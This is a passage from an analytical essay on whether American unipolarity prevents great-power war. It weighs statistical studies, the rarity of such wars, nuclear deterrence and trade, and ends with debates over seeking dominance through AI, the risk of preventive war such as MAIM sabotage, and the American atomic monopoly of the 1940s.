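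The timing is a problem for the preventive explanation, because Iran in early 2026 was much weaker than it had been three years earlier. Israel had badly damaged Iran's ally Hezbollah, the friendly government in Syria had fallen, and the strikes of June 2025 had damaged the nuclear program. Taliaferro raised the same difficulty about Iraq in 2003. One answer is that Iran could rebuild, so it was better for its enemies to attack while it was weak. Another is that they attacked because they thought they would win easily, which is closer to Layne's argument about temptation.

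Killing the supreme leader also suggests that the attackers wanted to do more than destroy centrifuges. In Monteiro's terms, this looks like offensive dominance. Israel's part in the war further weakens the link to unipolarity, because Israel would have feared an Iranian bomb under any distribution of power. It destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, during the Cold War, and the United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning the attack.

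The war also did not quickly achieve its preventive aim. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari 2026) reports that by late August the nuclear program was unresolved, Iran was still disrupting shipping, and the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support. In the earlier numerical example, a nuclear-armed enemy would do the unipole 20 units of harm, while a war would do it 10 and was certain to end the program. If the war had only an even chance of ending the program, attacking would merely break even when the unipole was sure that the program existed. A government that foresaw such poor odds would go to war only if it feared Iran much more or had some other aim. The American government is at least as likely to have underestimated how much the war would harm the United States. The paper quoted in The American Prospect would predict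 this mistake from a state whose military advantage makes a war look manageable at the start.

The Iran war's implications for polarity depend on how many poles there were in 2026. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) argue in *The Unipolar Delusion* that Washington still acts as if nobody can challenge its dominance, even though its officials have accepted the return of great-power competition. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that the system is still partly unipolar, the war is another case of a dominant state attacking a weak one with no protector. If Lind is right that China is a second pole, the war shows that a second pole does not restrain the first unless it is willing to take risks for the state under attack.

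## Whether dominance explains the absence of great-power war

A dominant state that fights more small wars could still make the world safer if it prevents war between great powers. No such war has occurred since the United States became the only pole, but this does not show that American dominance kept the peace. Political scientists have looked for better evidence in longer periods of history and considered what else might have kept the great powers from fighting.

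### What the statistical tests found

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the best-known early test in 1972. They measured how unequally military, industrial and demographic resources were distributed among the major powers from 1820 to 1965, and compared this with the amount of war that followed. In the nineteenth century, more war followed when a few states held most of the power, but in the twentieth, more war followed when the major powers were closer to equal.

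Wayman used the same index of inequality for 1815 to 1965, along with the share of major-power capabilities held by the two strongest states, mainly to study how large wars became once they began. Three-quarters of the wars were small when the top two states held more than half of those capabilities, while three-quarters were large, including both world wars, when they held less. But wars were no more frequent when power was spread out. Those years made up 34 percent of the period and had 27 percent of the wars.

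Wayman found that when alliance blocs loosened, less war followed in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more war followed in the nineteenth. He suggests that nineteenth-century states left their blocs when they expected a war, to keep as many potential allies as possible. If so, the loosening did not cause the danger of war.

Neither test isolates the effect of having one dominant state. Suppose one power has 40 percent of all capabilities and four others have 15 percent each. Measured by standard deviation, these shares are about as unequal as those in a system where two powers have 32 percent each and three have 12 percent each. The top two powers hold more than half in both systems, so Wayman's method would put a system with one clear leader in the same category as a system with two equal leaders.

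Thompson classified each year from 1494 to 1983 by polarity and measured the warfare among global powers. He found the least in unipolar and nearly unipolar years, slightly more in bipolar years and much more in multipolar ones, although in some periods bipolar years were as warlike as multipolar ones. This is the most direct historical support for the view that a single leader keeps the peace. But in the long-cycle theory he was testing, each leader emerges from a global war, so the years that followed may have been peaceful because the war had ruined the losers and exhausted the winners.

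Kim found that great-power war between 1648 and 1815 was more likely when the two sides were nearly equal in power, which also suggests that unequal power is more peaceful. But the stronger side's lead could come from its allies, so this is not quite evidence about a lone dominant state.

*A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama dissertation, applies a single method to several scholars' definitions of polarity, including Mearsheimer's and Modelski's. It looks at the outbreak of war between pairs of states, controlling for democracy, trade and international organizations. It ranks unipolarity as the most peaceful system, followed by bipolarity and then multipolarity.

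Wars may also last longer on average when there are more poles. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* finds initial support for this in wars between 1816 and 1992, using five measures of polarity and a hazards model, which estimates how likely an ongoing war is to end at each point. More poles could plausibly prolong wars because other powers can join the losing side and keep it fighting. But the data include at most three years of American unipolarity, so the finding is mostly about the difference between two poles and several.

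### Why the tests disagree

Scholars disagree about which wars were great-power wars. Mansfield (1988), in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, compares the main lists. Japan is a major power from 1895 on the Correlates of War list, but only from 1905, after it had defeated Russia, on a list by the political scientist Jack Levy. The Russo-Japanese War is therefore a war between great powers only on the first list.

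There is similar doubt about which states fought. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, describes a newer dataset, built with two colleagues, that adds the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War and China as a participant in the Vietnam War. Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea, so by this count the two poles of the Cold War fought each other, if only on a small scale.

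Mansfield finds that the main war datasets correlate poorly with one another. Even so, many of the central tests give much the same result whichever dataset he uses. The choice of dates for hegemony matters more, and scholars differ widely about those:

| Scholar | Years with a hegemon or world leader |
|---|---|
| Modelski | 1494–1580, 1609–1688, 1713–1802, 1815–1937, 1945–1980 |
| Levy | 1556–1588, 1659–1713, 1797–1815 |
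| Immanuel Wallerstein | 1625–1672, 1815–1873, 1945–1967 |
| Gilpin | 1815–1914, 1945–1980 |

Levy's hegemonic years include most of the Napoleonic Wars, while Gilpin's begin when those wars end. Researchers who use Levy's dates will therefore probably conclude that hegemony is violent, while those who use Gilpin's are much more likely to find it peaceful. Using Modelski's dates, Mansfield found that wars between states were relatively common when there was no leader, but Gilpin's and Wallerstein's dates gave him very different results. He ends the last period for Modelski and Gilpin in 1980 because his data stop there.

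Measures of polarity can also contradict each other about a single decade. Wayman's count of major-power alliances makes the 1950s the most bipolar decade since the Napoleonic Wars, but Bruce Bueno de Mesquita used a count of all the world's alliance clusters that puts the decade among the four most multipolar. That count gives a cluster of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. Bueno de Mesquita found that in the twentieth century more war followed when there were more clusters, the reverse of Wayman's result for major powers.

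"Unipolar" has an even more confusing history. Wayman defines a unipolar system as one in which no states are hostile enough to fear each other, and gives the Holy Alliance of 1820 as an example. Such a system is peaceful almost by definition and need not have a dominant state.

No year before 1990 meets Monteiro's criteria for unipolarity, so more data from earlier years cannot resolve the disagreement about it. Thompson's results may be right about leading naval powers but apply poorly to a state that leads both at sea and on land.

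### How much a quiet period can show

The great powers have not fought one another since the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, but that would not be surprising even if dominance made no difference. If wars between great powers start at random, at an average rate of two a century whether or not one state is dominant, the expected number in 35 years is 0.7, and the chance of having none is e^−0.7, or about 50 percent.

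This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one war does not affect the chance of another. Neither assumption is quite true, but the pattern they produce, called a Poisson distribution, fits the historical timing of wars fairly well. Mansfield notes that a good fit does not mean wars have no causes. Traffic deaths may follow a similar pattern even though every accident has a cause.

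Whether dominance explains the absence of great-power war depends largely on how often such wars usually occur. *War and Peace* (Levy, 2017) reports an average of one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) lists ten wars with major powers on both sides between 1816 and 2000, six of them in the twentieth century. The table shows what each rate implies for the years since the Soviet collapse and for the period since the Korean War ended in 1953.

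| Assumed rate | Wars per century | Chance of none in 35 years (1991–2026) | Chance of none in 73 years (1953–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's average for five centuries | 10 | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| Siverson and Ward's list, 1816–2000 | 5.4 | 15% | 2% |
| A little below Levy's count since 1900 | 2 | 50% | 23% |

Great-power wars were becoming rarer long before the United States could have been the cause. The lower rates are therefore a better guide to what to expect without American dominance than the five-century average, which makes the recent peace look extraordinary. At two wars a century, the peace would have to last 150 years before the chance of a quiet period that long fell to 5 percent.

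The same arithmetic shows how much 35 years without a great-power war should change someone's mind. Suppose a person starts with even odds between two possibilities: that dominance has no effect, or that it halves the rate from two wars a century to one. The chance of 35 quiet years is about 50 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second, so the person should raise the probability that dominance helps from 50 percent to about 59 percent. If the second possibility were instead that dominance prevents every great-power war, the probability would rise to only 67 percent.

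The 73 years since the Korean War are better evidence that something has changed. But more than half of them passed while there were two poles, so the change probably came before the United States became dominant. A supporter of unipolarity could reply that power was also unusually concentrated during the Cold War. This fits Wayman's findings, but it supports having few poles rather than only one.

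Long periods of peace have also occurred under multipolarity. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) describes the nineteenth century as extraordinarily peaceful. Siverson and Ward note that there were about 20 pairs of major powers in an average year between 1871 and 1913, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000. They consider the earlier peace more remarkable because more pairs could have gone to war, yet only Russia and Japan did. By 1913 that peace had lasted longer than the present period of unipolarity has, but it ended in a world war the following year.

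They also find that pairs of major powers have often gone more than forty years without fighting each other. Britain and France stayed at peace with each other from 1816 to 1940, although they had two arms races and Britain built a chain of coastal forts against a French invasion. These cases are a reason not to treat the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union as unique. They are less relevant to peace among all the great powers, which is harder to sustain because a war between any two would end it.

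### Nuclear weapons and the aversion to war

Legro (2011), in *Sell Unipolarity?*, challenges Wohlforth's argument that great powers fight over status because their ranking is unclear. If Wohlforth were right, the change from two superpowers to one should have changed how often great powers fought, but they did not fight each other in the later Cold War or after it. Legro suggests that nuclear deterrence or norms about war may explain the peace in both periods.

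Wohlforth could answer that even when there are no wars, the risk of one can still fall. The superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and nothing as dangerous happened between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. But this answer relies on judgments about how close crises came to war, and the end of the Cold War would have made such crises less likely even if the Soviet Union had stayed just as strong.

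The war in Ukraine is good evidence for the importance of nuclear weapons. The United States has armed Ukraine but refused to send its own troops, largely because it feared a war with a nuclear-armed Russia. American dominance cannot explain this restraint, since the stronger side held back. The restraint is easy to explain if both sides expected a direct war to be catastrophic.

Nuclear weapons do less to explain why states without them have stopped fighting each other. Germany and Italy have none, and few people worry that either will attack a neighbor. Mueller argues in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (2020) that neither nuclear weapons nor American power was necessary for the peace, because people in developed countries had turned against war between states. European writers and politicians routinely praised war as noble and cleansing before 1914, but such praise almost disappeared after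 the First World War.

The Second World War began only twenty years after the First, which is an obvious objection to this argument. Mueller answers that Japan had barely taken part in the First World War and had not learned its lesson, and that in Germany Hitler alone wanted another war. If Mueller is right about Hitler, a general aversion to war gives little protection when one determined leader controls a powerful state. Nuclear weapons may be more reliable then, because even a leader who likes war has reason to fear them.

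Mueller wrote in 2020 that the only international wars of the century so far were the American-led invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and that fears of an assertive Russia upsetting the world order were exaggerated. Reiter noted the same year that there had been no war between states for seventeen years, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. Less than two years later, Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. Mueller's explanation still fits the peace among the richest democracies, but it is a much less convincing reason to expect peace from every major power.

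### Democracy and trade

Other scholars attribute the peace to democracy, trade and international organizations. Reiter thinks these have together strongly protected against war between states. He credits the growth of trade in the 1990s with reducing conflict between Israel and Jordan and between China and Taiwan. But the European powers also traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914, so trade alone is not enough to prevent war.

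These causes are hard to separate from American dominance. Duck of Minerva's *Hegemony vs. Globalization* observes that trade and foreign investment rose to unprecedented levels in the early 1990s, just as the Cold War ended. The United States may have made that growth possible by protecting trade routes and supporting open markets. Globalization may in turn have helped the United States stay dominant.

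If American power spread democracy and trade, the Alabama dissertation understates the effect of dominance, because controlling for them removes part of what dominance achieved. If democracy and trade would have spread anyway, controlling for them is the right choice. Mueller suggests that both may be mostly results of peace, because countries that do not expect to fight each other find it easier to trade and to build common institutions.

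### What changed when the Soviet bloc dissolved

The evidence on smaller conflicts supports dominance more strongly. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller concluded that wars between states had become neither more nor less frequent since 1816, but he also found that the rate at which states started conflicts fell sharply as the Soviet bloc dissolved. The United States became the only pole at the same time, which might suggest that a single order is safer than two rival ones.

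Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation in *Hierarchy and war*. Braumoeller, a co-author, died before it was published. The paper uses "hierarchy" to mean an arrangement in which a strong state protects weaker ones in return for something, such as military bases or support at the United Nations. NATO and the Soviet bloc are examples. Van Beek and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out whether such arrangements cause wars or are a response to the danger of war.

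The simulation has 200 states, three of which can lead hierarchies. Two states are more likely to have a dispute if their material interests or forms of government are further apart. One then makes a demand without knowing exactly how damaging the other would find a war, so it sometimes asks for too much and they fight. This is Fearon's problem of private information. Joining a hierarchy helps a state because the leader shares intelligence with it and makes war more damaging for its opponents. In each round, every state works out whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks of membership, which are smaller for states whose form of government is close to the leader's.

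Van Beek and colleagues let the simulation settle, changed one condition, let it settle again and compared the number of wars. They did this 200 times for each change:

- When leaders became better at sharing information or at raising the cost of war for opponents, there were fewer wars both within hierarchies and between them.
- When disputes came to depend mostly on forms of government instead of material interests, wars within hierarchies fell and wars between them rose. States that were already likely to fight had sorted themselves into opposing camps.
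- When war became more costly and its costs more uncertain, more states joined a hierarchy.

In the simulation, rival hierarchies therefore affect where wars happen more than how many happen. They also tend to appear in dangerous times, because that is when states most want protection. Protection removes only some of the danger, so a historian would find rival blocs and frequent conflict together even if the blocs had prevented some wars. Van Beek and colleagues think this fits the early Cold War, when tension between the United States and the Soviet Union rose before the two blocs formed.

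The same reasoning may apply to the end of the Cold War. Mueller points out that under Mikhail Gorbachev the Soviet Union gave up its expansionary ideology while the military balance stayed about the same. If the hostility faded first, that could have caused both the decline in conflict and the breakup of the Soviet bloc, and American dominance may have had little to do with the decline in conflict.

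A simulation can show that this explanation is coherent, but not that it is correct. Van Beek and colleagues assume from the start that hierarchies make war less attractive, so it is not surprising that better hierarchies prevent wars in their model. Because they also give all states an equal chance of winning, the model cannot test Wohlforth's claim that a very large lead in power discourages challengers. The model is most useful as a reason not to infer from the Cold War record that a second bloc would by itself add many wars.

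### Whether unipolarity and peace merely coincide

In 2017 the political scientist Christopher Fettweis argued that American dominance and the decline in armed conflict were probably "epiphenomenal", meaning that neither caused the other. He examined the theory, the evidence and the psychology behind the belief that the United States keeps the peace, and found all three rather weak. He expected the peace to last long after unipolarity ended.

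The 1990s give his view some support. The United States cut its military spending by roughly a quarter in real terms and its forces in Europe from more than 300,000 to about 100,000. If peace depended closely on how much military power the United States supplied, these cuts should have made Europe more dangerous. Wars broke out in the former Yugoslavia, but the major European states showed no sign of preparing to fight each other.

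The Uppsala figures show that most kinds of conflict have increased since Fettweis wrote, so the broad decline he wanted to explain has partly reversed. But the peace among the great powers has lasted. If Lind is right that China is already a second pole, that peace has so far outlasted unipolarity, as Fettweis predicted.

Supporters of the dominance explanation have a good reply to the evidence from the 1990s. A much smaller American force could still deter an attack if everyone believed that the United States would send more troops once fighting began. On this view, deterrence depends on the promise to fight, which the United States maintained while it cut its forces. The best way to test this is to look at regions where the promise covered only some countries or some periods.

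Korea is the clearest case. The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and North Korea invaded the following year. American troops have stayed since the war ended in 1953, and Reiter judges that deterrence has largely contained North Korean aggression. The South was also very weak in 1950 and is now far richer than the North, so American forces may matter less today. The contrast between the two periods still suggests that their presence has helped prevent another invasion.

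The evidence from Europe is more disputed. Mueller cites historians who searched the Soviet archives and found no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. He concludes that nobody intended to start the war NATO was meant to deter. But the archives cannot show what Soviet leaders would have planned if American forces had left Europe, and Stalin did approve the invasion of South Korea after American troops had left there. More recently, Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, but no NATO member. This is what we would expect if American protection deters attack, although Russia may also care more about Ukraine than about the countries that were able to join.

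In South Asia, the United States had influence without a large military presence. Reiter credits American mediation with helping limit the crises between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002. This supports the view that an active United States is valuable, but not the claim that its troops deter war.

Comparing places with and without American protection can make that protection look less effective than it is. As van Beek and colleagues point out, states seek security arrangements when the danger of war is high. South Korea has American troops because it is in a dangerous place. Even if it has as many crises as a safe country without American troops, the troops may still have prevented a war.

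Together, the regional cases make it likely that American protection has prevented some wars. Like the studies of alliances, they are weaker evidence about the effect of unipolarity, because the United States deterred North Korea for nearly four decades while the Soviet Union was its equal.

### Whether the number of poles matters at all

Some scholars think the debate starts from a poor question. In *What was bipolarity?*, Wagner (1993) complains that nobody had ever clearly stated what distinguishes a bipolar system from a multipolar one. He argues that the important fact about the Cold War was that the Soviet Union came close to dominating the Eurasian continent in peacetime, a position that earlier states had been able to reach only through military victories. On his account, this mattered more than the fact that two states were stronger than the rest.

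Fearon (2010) takes a similar view in *Comments on R. Harrison Wagner's War and the State*. According to Wohlforth, Fearon lamented that researchers kept debating unipolarity long after Wagner had undermined the idea of bipolarity. This fits Fearon's own theory of war, in which the number of poles matters only if it changes what states know or can promise.

Legro objects that the effects scholars attribute to unipolarity usually depend on something else, such as the fairly benign American intentions that Walt credits for the lack of a hostile coalition. Legro also thinks polarity often results from states' choices. Japan and Germany were rich enough after the Cold War to build much larger armed forces, and the world had fewer strong military powers partly because they decided not to. If the reasons for that decision also made them peaceful, unipolarity would coincide with peace without causing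 it. Legro quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who found no solid scholarly grounds for thinking that polarity systematically affects the likelihood of war.

Grieco's conclusion is a little too strong if it means there is no evidence at all, since Thompson and the Alabama dissertation both found that unipolarity was the most peaceful system. But their results depend on definitions that other scholars reject, and tests using different definitions often disagree. A fairer conclusion is that the record is consistent with a moderate effect of polarity or with none.

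Wohlforth replies that Wagner's criticism applies to older theories, which tried to predict war from the distribution of power alone. Newer work combines unipolarity with other causes, such as nuclear weapons and the dominant state's strategy. This defense is reasonable, but it gives up much of the simple claim that unipolarity brings peace. Legro notes that a unipolar world led by Nazi Germany would have been very different from one led by the United States.

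## The claim for one dominant AI power and the risk of war on the way there

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to make one state or coalition much more dominant than the United States was in 1991. Several hope for this because they think a clear leader could prevent an arms race and set terms that other states would accept. They need to show both that the world would be safer under such a leader and that a state or coalition could gain that position without starting a great-power war.

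### What advocates of dominance want

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most complete form of dominance in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an AI far more capable than any person. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that independent states may never solve, such as arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war. One way to form a singleton is to gain what he later called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

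In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something more limited. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by scaling up quickly and limiting adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing with a superior opponent. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", but he sees no strong reason to think that AI inherently favors peace.

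Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more openly military argument that June. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he notes that the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He also argues that a two-year lead would give democracies time to make their AI systems safe, while a two-month lead would force them to rush.

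More recent versions still emphasize a large lead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made American technological dominance a national security goal. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* argued that tighter export controls could lock in an American and allied lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic thinks this would avoid a destabilizing neck-and-neck race and give the United States more influence over AI safety in China.

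These proposals differ greatly in how much freedom they would leave other states. A singleton goes beyond even strict hegemony, because no state would keep meaningful independence. The Action Plan's goal of American dominance is closer to ordinary unipolarity, in which other states keep their armies and can refuse the leader's requests. Amodei's coalition might not be a pole at all, since its members could disagree about when to use their advantage, much as Brooks and Wohlforth say of the European Union. Evidence that American leadership reduced war after 1991 is therefore of little use in judging a singleton, and Bostrom's argument that a singleton could end arms races does not support a lead of a year or two.

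Aschenbrenner's proposal is harder to classify. He describes a leading coalition, but he expects its lead to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A coalition with these capabilities could control other states whenever it chose.

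### Why the road to dominance is a separate problem

The United States became the only pole when the Soviet Union collapsed, without having to defeat it, and Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that sought dominance through AI would have to overtake rivals that were still strong and could see it happening. When Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to a side still sharpening its swords while its opponent set up a Gatling gun.

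Even a very peaceful period of dominance might not make up for the risk of war in reaching it. Suppose dominance would reduce the chance of a great-power war from 0.5 to 0.1 percent a year, but trying to achieve it had a 10 percent chance of causing one. Dominance would have to last about 25 years to offset the added risk. Bostrom himself warns that creating a singleton by force could be damaging and dangerous when opponents still have significant power. Zweibelson (2023), a strategist at US Space Command, uses the term "singleton paradox" for the idea that such an AI could either free the world from war or start a catastrophic one between those who have it and those still trying to build it.

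The rival would have an unusually strong motive for preventive war, because it would expect to lose the nuclear deterrent that keeps it safe. To illustrate its decision with invented numbers, suppose that losing the deterrent would do the rival 200 units of harm and that a nuclear war would do it 1,000. It could strike the leader's data centers with missiles, at a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, or launch a cyberattack on them, at a 1 percent risk.

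| | Missile strike | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from attacking | 100 | 10 |
| How likely disarmament must seem, if the attack is sure to stop the project | Above 50% | Above 5% |
| How likely disarmament must seem, if the attack has an even chance of stopping the project | Never worth it | Above 10% |

On these numbers, a state would have to be very worried before it launched missiles, but even a modest fear would justify sabotage. An attack that only delays the project is worth much less, unless the attacker can use the time to catch up or protect its deterrent.

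Aschenbrenner proposes a deal that could avoid this. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise China noninterference and a share of the benefits if China accepted limits on dangerous technology. He hopes this would avert a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But the deal has the kind of commitment problem Fearon described, because China would have to give up its chance to stop the United States in exchange for a promise it could no longer enforce. The offer would be more believable if it came earlier or left China with a deterrent that AI could not remove, but either change would mean giving up some of the dominance Aschenbrenner wants.

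*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to suggest why an AI race might lack the restraint of a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *I* the attacker's losses from the strike itself. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, victory must be worth more than about 20 when the strike has a 99 percent chance of working, but more than 1,020 when the chance is 50 percent. The threat of retaliation therefore gives both sides a strong reason to wait. In the model's AI race, neither side gains by waiting, because whoever finishes second is left with almost nothing and cannot retaliate, and holding back does not make a global catastrophe any less likely.

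### Whether AI could remove a nuclear deterrent

The model assumes that the winner of the race would completely dominate everyone else. Fearon, whose theory of war appears throughout this debate, doubts this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, but Fearon also uses the term for superintelligence.

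He argues that a disarming strike would require an enormous number of things to go right at once, and that nobody could test it beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or move weapons at random. If the attacker had excellent missile defenses, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. A state with swarms of AI-controlled drones would still have good reason not to invade a country that might destroy several of its cities.

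Fearon argues convincingly that an attacker would find it hard to be confident of disarming a large, well-prepared nuclear power. His argument is less reassuring about the period while the defender adapts. He accepts that if AI weakened existing deterrents, the arms race to restore them would itself be dangerous. A state that spread out its weapons or put them on higher alert might protect them from attack but make an accidental launch more likely.

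If Fearon is right, an AI leader would gain much less than Aschenbrenner expects, and its rivals would have less reason to attack. A larger gain would give them more reason. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar point about the case for racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is the reason to race for it, and states are rational and want to survive, then the race heightens the risk of great-power war.

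But leaders act on what they believe, and they could be wrong in either direction. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst (not the John Mueller who wrote about the aversion to war), stresses in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if no such strike were possible. Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that convincing governments that AI will be extremely powerful may make war more likely, but that keeping them uninformed seems irresponsible.

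### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to manage this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They expect great powers to act against any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the project would threaten other states whether it succeeded or its builders lost control of it. Those states could covertly sabotage the training of a model and ultimately attack data centers physically. If every state knows this, none should make an outright bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

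IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims about an American project: China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China would therefore act to stop the project, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The argument depends on all three, and it is uncertain whether China's leaders expect what the first claim says they would.

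The second claim depends on China knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Satellites can show a large data center, but a better training method leaves no visible trace. A state might therefore wait too long for proof or attack a harmless project on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro found the same difficulty with secret nuclear programs. MAIM also requires a state to strike before the event it fears, whereas in the Cold War each side could wait to retaliate until the other had attacked.

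Deterrence also depends on sabotage working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but expects it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If developers could protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. In the numerical example, better security would leave the rival with missile strikes as its only option. It would then attack less often, but any attack would be far more likely to start a large war. This is a problem because good security is also the best protection against theft by criminals and other states.

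*Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superintelligence, examines what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. It describes a regime in which states limit their own AI development as well as threaten each other's. The limits matter because a threat deters only if the target is safe when it complies. China would have little reason to restrain its AI projects if it expected the United States to sabotage them anyway or to continue developing its own AI.

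*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, argues that building superintelligence gives states reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This is a fair answer to critics who blame the proposal for the whole danger of sabotage. But announcing the threat of sabotage could still increase that danger by leading each side to treat every technical failure as an attack.

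Others at RAND would rather reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) advises the United States to prepare to withstand an adversary's advances in AI, without relying on winning the race or slowing it down. A state confident that it could survive a rival's lead has much less reason to start a war over it. This approach assumes that a lead would be survivable. Fearon thinks it would be, but Aschenbrenner disagrees.

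The most direct study of the risk of war, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. It found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense because a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a stronger opponent over a technology that may not work, whereas a state that already has AGI knows more about what it could do and may have better means of attacking. These judgments rest on scenarios because nobody has built AGI yet. Even a low probability could be too high if the result might be a nuclear war.

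### The American atomic monopoly

The United States has once before been the only state with a revolutionary weapon. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates its nuclear monopoly from the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. American leaders knew the monopoly would end, and they considered both sharing control of the technology and using force to preserve their monopoly.

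*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control of atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, the first by the physicist Niels Bohr. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under it, an international authority would control dangerous atomic work everywhere, no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union answered the same month with the Gromyko Plan, under which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons.

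Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin rejected the American plan because the West could easily outvote him, which would have secured American dominance for a generation. He would also have had to stop building his own bomb before he had one. Stalin did not trust the terms even though the Americans offered to give up their monopoly. This is discouraging for Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, because the United States would be offering it while intending to keep its lead.

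Some prominent people wanted to use or threaten force. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that Soviet spies had already obtained much of the bomb's design and that war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had an arsenal. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he therefore favored a nuclear attack on Moscow before then. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested an ultimatum to force the Soviet Union to accept a world government.

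The United States did neither, partly because its atomic monopoly gave it less of an advantage than it seemed to. In 1947 it had at most a few dozen bombs, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

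American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1948 American intelligence put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, four years after the Soviet Union in fact tested one. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war both because it would probably fail to defeat the Soviet Union and because most Americans would find it repugnant. It is unclear from the record whether the moral objection alone would have prevented an attack that looked easy.

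The Soviet Union, the weaker side, did not start a war either, but used espionage and a crash program to catch up. Stalin also defied the United States during its nuclear monopoly by blockading West Berlin in June 1948. So a state can be years ahead in the most important weapon of its time and still be far from a decisive strategic advantage.

This history supports Burdette and Demelash's judgment that the risk is low. It also supports their finding about who is more likely to attack, since the serious calls for preventive war came from people in the leading states. But two of the conditions that kept the peace might be missing with AI. Shulman (2011) notes that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI sped up technical progress enough, gaps of that size would let the leader secure a monopoly while losing far fewer lives and using far fewer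 resources than the United States would have in the 1940s, which would make an attack more tempting. Leaders who expect their rival to be only months behind would also not believe they had years to decide.

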